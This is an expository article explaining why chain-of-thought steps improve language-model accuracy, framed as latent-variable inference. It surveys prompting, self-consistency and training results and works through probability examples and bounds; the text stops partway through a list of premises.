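# Chain-of-thought as latent-variable inference: why intermediate steps help in-context learning

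## Chain-of-thought demonstrations and the probability behind them

A chain of thought (CoT) is a series of intermediate steps between a question and its answer. Large language models answer many arithmetic and logic questions more accurately when they write such steps first, and a few solved examples in the prompt (the text a user supplies) are usually enough to make them do so. One family of theories explains this improvement as statistical inference. In this view, the solved examples are evidence about which task the model faces, the steps represent intermediate values that the question leaves unstated, and the model answers by inferring these hidden quantities, or latent variables.

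### Next-token prediction and in-context learning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. To produce a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so that each token becomes part of the input for the next, until the reply is complete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens.

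A trained language model can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability, known as in-context learning, in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Their prompts typically contained 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, called demonstrations, followed by one unsolved case for the model to complete. The prompt "grass is green, apple is red, sky is" contains two demonstrations, and a capable model continues with "blue". Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one seen in training. The latent-variable theories start from the second view.

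### One question, three prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated the method they introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with this question: If a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, how many does it have now?

With answer-only demonstrations, the prompt opens with a similar problem (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three) and gives only the answer, 11. The cafeteria question follows. In the paper's illustration, the model answered directly, without writing any intermediate steps, and gave 27, which is wrong.

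With worked demonstrations, the prompt contains the same problem about Roger but adds a short solution before the answer of 11: he started with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model answered the cafeteria question in the same form, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3, then adding 6 to get the correct answer, 9.

An instruction can replace the demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) left out the solved examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model then wrote out a solution. They prompted it again with the question, that solution and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. This method is usually called zero-shot CoT because the prompt contains no solved examples.

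Kojima and colleagues compared the formats on one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from the GPT-3 family, using two sets of arithmetic word problems. The harder set, GSM8K, comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has about 8,500 grade-school problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Steps before the answer | GSM8K | MultiArith |
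|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | none | no | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| Answer-only demonstrations | 8 | no | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Instruction to think step by step | none | yes | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Worked demonstrations | 8 | yes | 48.7% | 93.0% |

Most of the difference in accuracy is between the rows with steps and the rows without. Adding demonstrations also helped, but only when they included steps. On GSM8K, going from two demonstrations to eight raised accuracy from 41.3% to 48.7% with worked demonstrations but left it at 15.6% with answer-only ones. Each setting was run only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

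### The 2022 results

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked demonstrations by hand and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, replacing answer-only demonstrations with worked ones raised accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9% for the largest version of Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) and from 15.6% to 46.9% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The PaLM result slightly exceeded the previous best of 55%, which had required fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) and a separate model to check solutions.

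The method tended to make small models slightly worse. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and the authors noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. The method also did little for easy problems. On a set of one-step word problems, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without steps in the demonstrations, and GPT-3 scored about two points lower with them. A theory of why steps help should allow for both results.

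Wei and colleagues also tested which feature of the worked format was responsible, using LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K with answer-only demonstrations and 14.3% with worked ones. When the demonstrations led the model to write a row of dots in place of the steps, it scored 6.4%. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so having an explanation in the prompt was not enough. Writing only an equation gave 5.4%, although it did help on easier problem sets. The style of the prose mattered much less, as worked demonstrations written by two other people gave 15.5% and 17.6%. Wei and colleagues then read 50 of the model's solutions that ended in the right answer and found the reasoning sound in all but two.

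The effect also occurs in fine-tuning. Cobbe and colleagues had already fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

All of these scores are now historical, since current reasoning models write steps without being prompted. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that users cannot turn this off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting that skips it on GPT-6 Astra.

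### The puzzle

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) note in *Why think step by step?* that reasoning "does not give us any new data from the world", yet it improves our conclusions. When a model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, the step depends only on the prompt, the model's parameters and perhaps some randomness in the choice of tokens, so it adds no new information about the cafeteria. A reasoner that knew all the relevant probabilities and had unlimited time to calculate would put the same probability on 9 apples with or without the written steps. If steps help a real model, it must fall short of that ideal in some way that writing makes up for. Its training may have taught it the links between neighbouring steps better than the link from question to answer, or it may be unable to do enough calculation before a single token.

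The puzzle is about the steps that a model writes for itself. A person wrote the steps in demonstrations, and those may well give the model information about the task that bare answers do not. Kojima and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much each kind of step contributes. On GSM8K, adding eight worked demonstrations to the bare question gains 38.3 percentage points, and adding only the instruction, which supplies no worked steps, gains 30.3. These figures do not fully separate the two effects, because worked demonstrations also lead the model to write its own steps. But they suggest that what the model learns from demonstrations could not be the whole explanation.

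### Notation and basic probability

A small example from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, fixes the notation. The task is to find a country's telephone code and double it. The version of ChatGPT they tested wrote that Japan has code 81 and answered 162 when given two worked demonstrations, but got the answer wrong when the demonstrations showed only answers. The table adds France as a second demonstration.

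| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the new question | Japan |
| z | the steps z₁, z₂, … between question and answer | Japan has code 81 |
| y | the answer | 162 |
| D | the n demonstrations in the prompt | United States, code 1, answer 2; France, code 33, answer 66 |
| θ | a task that could have generated the demonstrations | double the code |
| θ* | the task that did generate them | double the code |
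| p, q | true probabilities (p) and the model's (q) | |

Answer-only demonstrations contain questions and answers but no z. The letter H stands for the number of parts that follow a question, counting the answer as one, so H = 2 here and direct answering has H = 1. (Hu and colleagues treat question, steps and answer as one numbered series, with the question as z₀ and the answer as z_H.)

A *conditional probability*, written p(y | x), is the probability of y given that x holds. If 30 days out of 100 are cloudy and it rains on 12 of those 30, the probability of rain given cloud is 12/30, or 0.4. Everything a language model produces is of this kind. With two steps, for instance, the probability that it writes a particular solution and answer is a product of such terms, each conditional on all the text before it:

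q(z₁, z₂, y | x, D) = q(z₁ | x, D) × q(z₂ | x, D, z₁) × q(y | x, D, z₁, z₂)

A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable that affects what we observe. The rule "double the code" is latent in an answer-only prompt because it determines every answer but isn't written there. When a model answers directly, the intermediate steps are latent too, because the country's code affects the answer but doesn't appear in the text.

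To *marginalise* is to remove an unobserved variable by summing over all its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Prystawski and colleagues give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Suppose a model puts probability 0.9 on the capital being Paris and 0.1 on Lyon, and thinks an oceanic climate 0.8 likely for Paris and 0.3 likely for Lyon. Its probability for an oceanic climate should then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. In general,

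p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

and the latent-variable account of written steps begins from this sum.

A *prior* is the probability of a latent variable's value before we see the evidence, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For tasks and demonstrations it reads

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Σ_θ′ p(D | θ′) p(θ′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every candidate task θ′. Imagine only two candidates, doubling the code and adding one to it, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The answer-only demonstration "United States, 2" fits both rules equally well, because 2 × 1 and 1 + 1 are the same number, and so the posterior for doubling remains at 0.8. The demonstration "France, 66" rules out adding one and raises the posterior to 1.

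The theories also need a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. Hu and colleagues use the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for two distributions over answers is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit: a model that gives zero probability to something that can happen has infinite divergence. When only one answer is possible, the sum reduces to −log q(y) for that answer. Take a model that has seen just the American demonstration and weighs the two rules by their posteriors. For Japan it gives probability 0.8 to 162 and 0.2 to 82, and its divergence from the truth is −log 0.8, about 0.22 with natural logarithms. Adding the French demonstration brings this down to zero. The error that the bounds of Hu and colleagues control is

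KL( p(y | x, θ*) ‖ q(y | x, D) )

or, in words, the divergence between the answers that the true task would give and the answers that the model gives after reading the prompt. This is a different quantity from accuracy on GSM8K, where a problem counts as solved if the one answer the model commits to is right, however narrowly that answer won. A lower divergence usually goes with higher accuracy, but a theorem about the first is not automatically a theorem about the second.

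Finally, some pairs of tasks are harder to tell apart than others, and for this Hu and colleagues use the squared *Hellinger distance*. It can be written as one minus the overlap between two distributions:

Hel²(p₁, p₂) = 1 − Σ_s √( p₁(s) p₂(s) )

Here s runs over everything a demonstration could contain, and p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of demonstrations under the two tasks. The squared distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no demonstration could come from both tasks. In the example of doubling versus adding one, if one question in ten concerns a country with code 1, answer-only demonstrations look the same under both rules a tenth of the time, and the squared distance is 0.9. If each demonstration also showed its arithmetic, 2 × 1 under one rule and 1 + 1 under the other, even the American example would reveal the rule, and the distance would be 1.

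## The sum over hidden steps

In a prompt with worked demonstrations, the task θ (in the telephone-code example, the rule "double the code") and the steps z for the new question (Japan's code) are still unstated.

Papers on CoT call either of these "the latent variable", but the two behave differently. All the demonstrations share one task, so each one adds evidence about θ, while the steps belong to a single question. A thousand demonstrations about other countries could settle the rule beyond doubt without revealing that Japan's code is 81, which the model must have learned in training. Many of the papers below use θ for the model's parameters, but here it always means the task.

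| Prompt | Task θ | Steps in the demonstrations | Steps for the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only demonstrations | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Worked demonstrations | hidden | visible | hidden until the model writes them |
| Instruction to think step by step | hidden | no demonstrations | hidden until the model writes them |

The statistical model of Hu and colleagues contains both variables, one nested inside the other:

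p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(θ | x, D) Σ_z p(z | x, θ) p(y | x, z, θ)

This section covers the inner sum, which runs over the possible steps under one fixed task. The outer sum averages the results over tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability. The next section covers how a model might infer those weights.

### The identity and an example

If we average over tasks first, only the steps remain hidden:

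p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(z | x, D) p(y | x, z, D)

This is the marginalisation formula again, with the demonstrations D added as evidence. It holds for any probability distribution, whatever the task.

Take three variables A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1, where A is the question, B the step and C the answer. Suppose that P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.8 and P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1, and that A affects C only through B. There are two routes from A=1 to C=1:

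P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73

If A also influenced C directly, the second factor in each product would have to depend on A too, as it does in the general identity.

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote down this sum for CoT prompting in *Language Model Cascades*. They define a cascade as a probabilistic program whose variables are pieces of text and whose probabilities come from a language model. The simplest cascade has a question, a thought and an answer, and is conditioned on worked demonstrations. Larger cascades add variables, such as the verdict of a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is valid. Fixing that verdict at "valid" gives more weight in the sum to thoughts that look sound to the verifier.

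Dohan and colleagues also noted that nobody can calculate the sum for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible chains of 50 tokens. So every practical method replaces the sum with something that takes less computation, usually a single chain.

### Where a benefit can come from

A model that had learned all the probabilities in the example, including the direct one, would answer 1 in 73% of runs when asked for C straight away. If asked to write B first, it would write B=1 in 90% of runs and then answer 1 in 80% of those. It would write B=0 in the other 10% of runs and then answer 1 in 10% of those, so it would again answer 1 in 73% of runs overall. Whatever the right answer is, this model would give it equally often with and without the step. If a model's direct and chained answers already agree in this way, writing steps doesn't improve its accuracy on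 average.

The claim applies to answers drawn at random from the model's distribution. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and then writing out a chain and answering directly can give different answers. Suppose one chain has probability 0.4 and leads to answer *a*, while three others have probability 0.2 each and all lead to *b*. Following the most probable chain gives *a*. But *b* is the more probable answer, with a total probability of 0.6, and a model that had learned the sum would give *b* when answering directly.

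A language model's direct and chained probabilities for an answer need not agree. The direct probability is what the network outputs right after the question, while the chained one results from running the same network many times on longer and longer texts. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one symbol for the sum over thinking traces and another for the "non-thinking probability". *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction in its notation.

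Worked demonstrations may beat answer-only ones for one or more of three reasons: they give more information about the task, the model learned the direct link from question to answer badly, or it cannot do enough computation before answering directly. The last two are hard to tell apart from the model's outputs, since in both cases the direct answer differs from the one given by the model's own sum over hidden steps.

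Each formal result tends to isolate one reason that intermediate steps help. Hu and colleagues prove that worked demonstrations do at least as well as answer-only ones on average, over tasks drawn from the prior and prompts drawn from those tasks. Their proof assumes a perfectly pretrained model, whose direct and chained probabilities agree by definition, so all the benefit comes from the demonstrations rather than the steps the model writes for itself. The theorem therefore cannot explain the gain that Kojima and colleagues got from an instruction alone.

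Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) consider the badly learned link in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. They think a latent-variable model is useful when p(y | x) is harder to model than p(z | x) and p(y | x, z), because it replaces one difficult inference with a chain of easier ones.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how closely seven current models satisfy the identity. Potash gave each model short sets of records, such as a news source's track record or a fault-inspection log. From these, each model estimated, in separate calls, the probability of an event, the probability of each state of a hidden variable (such as whether the source is careful), and the probability of the event given each state. The direct probability should equal the sum computed from the other two sets of answers. The average difference was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and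 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. It was larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and remained larger when Potash reworded the questions.

The models reasoned before every reply, including the "direct" ones, so this test doesn't compare answers with and without steps. The best models' direct answers may match their sums because the models worked out those sums before answering. When the two differ, the sum isn't always the better estimate. In the cases of large disagreement, Gemini's sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answers had the smaller average error. Breaking a question into steps helps only if the model's probabilities for the steps are good.

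### One chain is one sample

When a model writes a chain and then answers, it draws one z from q(z | x, D) and continues from there instead of calculating the sum. In the three-variable example, the probability of C=1 is 0.8 after a chain that contains B=1 and 0.1 after one that contains B=0. Over many chains these probabilities average 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so one chain gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the sum. Averaging ten independent chains cuts the standard deviation to about 0.07. Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten in their experiments so that most of the remaining error would be bias rather than sampling noise.

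A user usually sees even less than this, only one answer drawn after one chain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed sampling many chains for the same question, ignoring the reasoning and returning the most common final answer, a procedure the paper calls "sample-and-marginalize". In the example with answers *a* and *b*, this procedure would return *b*.

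Wang and colleagues used the worked demonstrations of Wei and colleagues, sampled 40 chains per question, and took a vote on the answer. On GSM8K this raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%, and that of code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters, gained little, going from 4.1% to 7.3%, as the latent-variable view would predict. As the number of chains grows, the vote converges on the answer with the most total support in the model, even if that answer is wrong. For PaLM, the right answer seems to have had the most support on about three quarters of the problems, while the greedy chain reached it on little more than half.

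Another of their comparisons fits the same reading. One might expect a vote to improve if probable chains counted for more. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each chain by its probability, and PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 59.9%, hardly better than greedy decoding. The likely explanation is double counting. Probable chains already turn up more often in the sample, so a plain count weights them correctly, and multiplying by the probability again amounts to squaring it. In the example, squaring gives *a* a score of 0.4² = 0.16 and *b* a score of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the wrong answer wins. (When Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights for the length of the chain, accuracy returned to 74.1%, but the adjusted weights were all so similar that this was nearly a plain count.)

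Voting works only if answers can be matched exactly. Two correct programs rarely consist of the same characters, so each would get one vote. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, get round this by working with the distribution of answers after summing over chains, and raising each answer's total probability to a power K. As K grows, this distribution concentrates on the best-supported answer, so that self-consistency becomes a limiting case. For whole-number K there is a convenient identity:

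q(y | x)^K = E[ q(y | x, z₁) × … × q(y | x, z_K) ]

where the average is over K independently sampled chains. The product is large only for answers that are plausible after every one of the K chains. Their algorithm approximates it by sampling the chains first and then writing one answer, token by token, favouring tokens that are likely after several chains at once. On Qwen models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters it outperformed the alternatives at writing code. In mathematics, where answers are short and easy to match, it came close to plain voting.

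### How many chains a vote needs

Hu and colleagues bound the chance that a vote over K chains returns the wrong answer:

P(wrong vote) ≤ 2|L| exp( −3Kε² / (24 + 8ε) )

Here |L| is the number of possible outputs, and ε is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The chance that the vote picks a wrong answer falls exponentially as K grows, but halving ε roughly quadruples the number of chains needed.

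With ten possible outputs and a lead of 0.2, each chain adds −0.0047 to the exponent, so the bound on the error for K chains is 20 × exp(−0.0047K). Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% takes about 1,280 chains. Wang and colleagues used 40, which gives a bound of 16.6. A bound on a probability is uninformative when it is above 1, and this one stays above 1 until K reaches 640.

The bound is loose, so 40 chains are almost certainly not far too few. When ε = 1, every chain gives the right answer and one would be enough, but the formula still gives 64. For a more realistic check, suppose only two answers compete, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so that the lead is again 0.2. Calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, the chance of a wrong majority (splitting ties evenly) is about 10% with 40 chains and below 5% with 70. The bound is loose because it has to cover every possible distribution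 with the same lead, and because its proof gives up some precision to get a simple formula. It is good evidence that the chance of error falls exponentially, but a poor guide to how many chains to sample.

The conditions attached to the bound matter more in practice. Hu and colleagues define the lead under the true task, p(y | x, θ*), but the model generates the chains from the prompt alone. The bound therefore requires enough demonstrations to bring the model's distribution close to the true task's, and even then it holds with high probability over the choice of demonstrations, not for every prompt. It also assumes a perfectly pretrained model and a new question of the same kind as the demonstrations. If the prompt leads the model to infer the wrong task, adding more votes will not correct the answer.

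### Steps sampled when the answer is known

So far the model has drawn its steps from q(z | x), before it knows the answer. (The demonstrations, where there are any, stay fixed from here on and drop out of the notation.) Someone who already has the right answer can ask which steps probably led to it. By Bayes' rule,

q(z | x, y) = q(z | x) q(y | x, z) / Σ_z′ q(z′ | x) q(y | x, z′)

and the denominator is our sum again. In the three-variable example, B=1 has probability 0.9 before the answer is known. Learning that C=1 raises this to 0.72/0.73, or about 0.99, and learning that C=0 lowers it to 0.18/0.27, or about 0.67.

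A model answering a new question can't use this distribution, because the answer is what it is looking for. A model in training can. Datasets of questions with answers are plentiful, while written solutions are scarce and expensive, and the sum offers a way to train on the answers alone. We adjust the parameters to raise

log q(y | x) = log Σ_z q(z | x) q(y | x, z)

averaged over the dataset. The gradient of this quantity, which is the direction in which to change the parameters, has a simple form:

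∇ log q(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x, y) ∇ log q(z, y | x)

This means sampling steps that explain the known answer, then making the model more likely to write those steps and that answer. The sampling is difficult because a language model writes from left to right, so to choose an early token with the right probability, it would have to account for every way the chain could continue to the known answer.

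The obvious method is to let the model write chains and keep those that reach the correct answer. STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this. When the model fails, STaR also gives it the correct answer and prompts it for a justification. Dohan and colleagues pointed out that STaR resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting the model. But keeping only the correct chains is inefficient on hard problems, where training matters most. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it needs a hundred chains on average to produce one usable example.

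Two papers from 2023 treated the sampling problem more directly. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) used Markov-chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a distribution through a series of random moves from one sample to the next. Their algorithm, TRICE, stores one chain for every training question. In each round the current model writes a new chain, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the right answer. A hard question that the model has solved once therefore continues to contribute to training. TRICE also learns from failed chains, through a correction that makes them less likely. It outperformed STaR on GSM8K and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and it also outperformed fine-tuning on solutions written by people.

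Hu, Jain and colleagues trained a model to produce the right samples directly. This is called amortised inference because one round of training replaces a new search for every question. They used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are trained to make the probability of each output proportional to a given score, here the joint probability of question, steps and answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a score, and the model tends to settle on a few high-scoring chains, whereas a GFlowNet should sample all the good ones in proportion to their scores.

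When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, a 6-billion-parameter model produced some numbers much more often than others. Rewarding it for valid numbers removed the invalid ones but left this imbalance, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's outputs and a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. On integer arithmetic with 50 worked examples, GFlowNet training outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning by 63%.

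All of these methods change the model's parameters, so their success is evidence that the sum is a good training target, but only indirect evidence about what a fixed model does with a prompt.

### Newer training methods

Most work since 2025 replaces the logarithm of the sum with a lower bound that is easier to optimise. For any distribution r over steps,

log q(y | x) ≥ Σ_z r(z) log q(y | x, z) − KL( r(z) ‖ q(z | x) )

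Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound, and they call methods that use it *variational*. The bound is higher when r favours steps that make the known answer likely, and lower when r favours steps that the model is unlikely to write unaided. The two sides are equal when r is the posterior q(z | x, y).

The easiest choice is to let r be the model's ordinary distribution, q(z | x). The penalty is then zero, and the bound is the average log-probability of the right answer over chains written without seeing it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains on this version, which needs no program to check answers but gives a looser bound. With C=1 as the known answer in the three-variable example, the bound is 0.9 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.43, while the true value is log 0.73 = −0.31. The gap of 0.12 is the KL divergence from the ordinary distribution of steps to the posterior.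 This divergence is large on hard questions, because few of the chains the model writes without seeing the answer lead to it.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train a second model to write traces with the answer supplied as a hint. Such a model can learn to copy the answer into the trace instead of reasoning towards it, so it needs careful training. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Their method averaged 55.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for fine-tuning. Without the hint, their method averaged 48.2%, so the improvement seems to come from supplying the answer rather than from the variational method itself.

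The same paper applies the sum to standard reinforcement learning. Methods that reward a model for correct final answers also move it towards the posterior over steps, but they weight each question by how often the model already solves it. Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for GRPO, the most widely used of these methods, that gives a question solved 90% of the time nine times the weight of one solved 10% of the time. Training on the logarithm of the sum removes this bias towards easy questions.

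In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with hints, a mismatch between training and use. A model may become good at explaining answers it has seen without getting better at finding them. Their method trains one model on chains written from the question alone and chains written with the answer in view, switching between the two at random. They report a 12.4% improvement over the base model, but only 2.3% over the strongest competing method that also works without an answer checker.

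The hidden steps can also be continuous internal states instead of text. *ReGuLaR* (2026) uses such states as its hidden variables, with each one standing for a segment of a written chain. It trains the model with the lower bound to pass through these states instead of writing out the words.

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, measured how much seeing the answer helps a model write useful chains. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target. Korman trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO until it stopped improving, then trained a separate "inverse" model to write chains from the question and answer together. On puzzles that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, its own chains led it to a correct answer in 9% of attempts, compared with 45% for the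 inverse model's chains. On hard GSM8K problems, the figures were 7% and 15%. Korman attributes the smaller effect to the form of the answers. A Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the reasoning, while a GSM8K answer is a single number.

One round of fine-tuning on these chains, mixed with the original model's own correct chains, also raised that model's accuracy without hints on hard Countdown puzzles from 8% to 19%. Further GRPO training on the same new puzzles reached 23%, but it used more compute and did worse when the model had 8 or 32 attempts at each puzzle.

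The inverse model also helps choose among answers. It can calculate how probable a chain is, assuming the answer it led to is right. On Countdown, picking the answer with the highest score was correct 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. The score reflects how well each chain fits its answer, as well as how many chains reach that answer, which is all a vote counts.

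## Inferring the task from worked examples

Nobody programs a language model to calculate the posterior weights in the outer sum, so the theory has to explain why training on next-token prediction would make a model behave as if it were calculating them.

### Documents with a hidden concept

The usual starting point is *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, in which Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of inference already helps a model predict ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognises one can predict the next words more accurately. The same inference helps with a prompt that pairs Einstein with German and Gandhi with Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

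In the mathematical version, every training document has a hidden concept θ, which represents the task. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. In this model, a hidden state (name, nationality, occupation) changes at random from token to token, and each state produces its own typical tokens. The true probability of the next token is the average of its probabilities under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability given the preceding tokens. A language model that has learned the true probabilities must reproduce that average.

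Prompts are not ordinary documents, however. Biographies almost never go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such awkward joins could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept wins in the end if, for every wrong concept θ,

Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side sums, over the tokens of a typical demonstration, how strongly each favours the true concept over θ. The right side bounds the misleading evidence at the start of a demonstration and at the separator (such as a line break) between demonstrations. If the condition holds, the posterior concentrates on θ* as demonstrations accumulate, and the model's top answer becomes the most probable answer under the true concept. Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they contain more informative tokens for each boundary between demonstrations. The theorem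 covers only the top answer, and only in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. It did not rise when all the training text had one concept, when tokens followed each other at random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

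One result fits the theory less well. A 12-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and an LSTM, an older type of network, had similar losses on held-out text, 1.33 and 1.35, but given 64 demonstrations, the transformer was right on 81% of prompts and the LSTM on 96%. Prompts are rare under the training distribution, so a model can handle them badly without raising its average loss much. A good fit to the training text therefore doesn't guarantee good inference from a prompt.

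### From concepts to reasoning steps

A hidden Markov model is a crude description of language. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) allows any distribution in which a writer first picks an intention and then writes a message to convey it. The ambiguity ε of a message is the total posterior probability of all intentions other than the writer's true one. If a model has learned the distribution of messages exactly, the probability it gives to any reply is within ε of that reply's probability under the true intention.

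Jiang also claims that the ambiguities of independent demonstrations multiply, so that two demonstrations with ambiguity 0.2 would leave 0.04. That can't be right in general. In the earlier telephone example, the United States and Canada both have code 1, so "United States, 2" and "Canada, 2" each fit both doubling the code (prior 0.8) and adding one to it (0.2). The first demonstration leaves an ambiguity of 0.2, and by Bayes' rule it stays at 0.2 however many such demonstrations we add.

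Jiang treats a chain of thought as a sequence of intentions. A direct jump from the question to the conclusion may be rare in the training text, while the last step of a familiar chain is common, so the conclusion becomes more probable once the correct intermediate steps are given. This explains why steps help when someone else supplies them, but not why they would help when the model writes its own. Jiang assumes a model that has learned the distribution exactly, and the three-variable example showed that such a model gains nothing on average from steps it writes itself.

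Jiang's account of in-context learning assumes a single intention behind all the demonstrations, but a worked solution has several. In the problem about Roger's tennis balls, one sentence states how many he had, the next calculates how many he bought, and the last adds the two numbers. Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues (2023) allow for this in *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* with a model that has two hidden levels, a context and a series of intentions. The context, such as doing arithmetic, stays fixed and corresponds to the task θ, while the intentions change. Each intention depends on the context and on all earlier intentions and messages, and produces one message. The demonstrations share a context but can differ in their intentions and length.

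Suppose all contexts are equally probable beforehand and the model has learned the distribution exactly. Then for any chain, and demonstrations s₁ to s_n,

| q(chain | x, D) − p(chain | x, θ*) | ≤ 2 · ε(x)/(1 − ε(x)) · Π_i ε(s_i)/(1 − ε(s_i))

where ε now measures uncertainty about the context and the intentions together. A demonstration tightens the bound only if its ambiguity is below one half. When the priors are unequal, Tutunov and colleagues multiply each factor in the product by the ratio of the true context's prior to the smallest prior. This repairs the telephone example: each uninformative demonstration contributes 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1, and the bound stays where it was.

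Any particular chain of several sentences has a very small probability, so a bound on the absolute difference is informative only if the bound is even smaller. The bound also applies to the chains that the true context would produce, whether or not their reasoning is correct. Tutunov and colleagues left experiments to future work.

### One task behind every step

Hu and colleagues simplify the hidden structure again. In their main model there are no separate intentions. One task θ governs every step, and each step can depend on all the earlier ones:

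x = f_θ(noise), z_h = F_θ(x, z₁, …, z_{h−1}, noise)

The answer y is the last element of this series. Because of the noise, one task can produce many questions, and each question can have more than one solution. When H = 1, the model reduces to answer-only demonstrations, so it covers prompts both with and without intermediate steps.

Hu and colleagues also assume that each training document consists of solved examples of one task, and that the model learns to predict every part of an example from everything before it. A prompt with worked demonstrations then has the same form as a training document. This avoids the awkward joins between examples that Xie and colleagues had to control, and it gives a result that is exact for any number of demonstrations rather than only in the limit. The assumption is less realistic, however, since few web pages are lists of worked solutions to a single type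 of problem.

### Deriving the average over tasks

The result, their Lemma 1, has four premises:

1. Every training document comes from a hidden task, drawn from a prior.
2. The model has learned the resulting distribution exactly, which takes infinitely many documents and a network flexible enough to represent it.
3. The demonstrations and the new question are independent draws from one task.
4. The prompt has nonzero probability under the training distribution.

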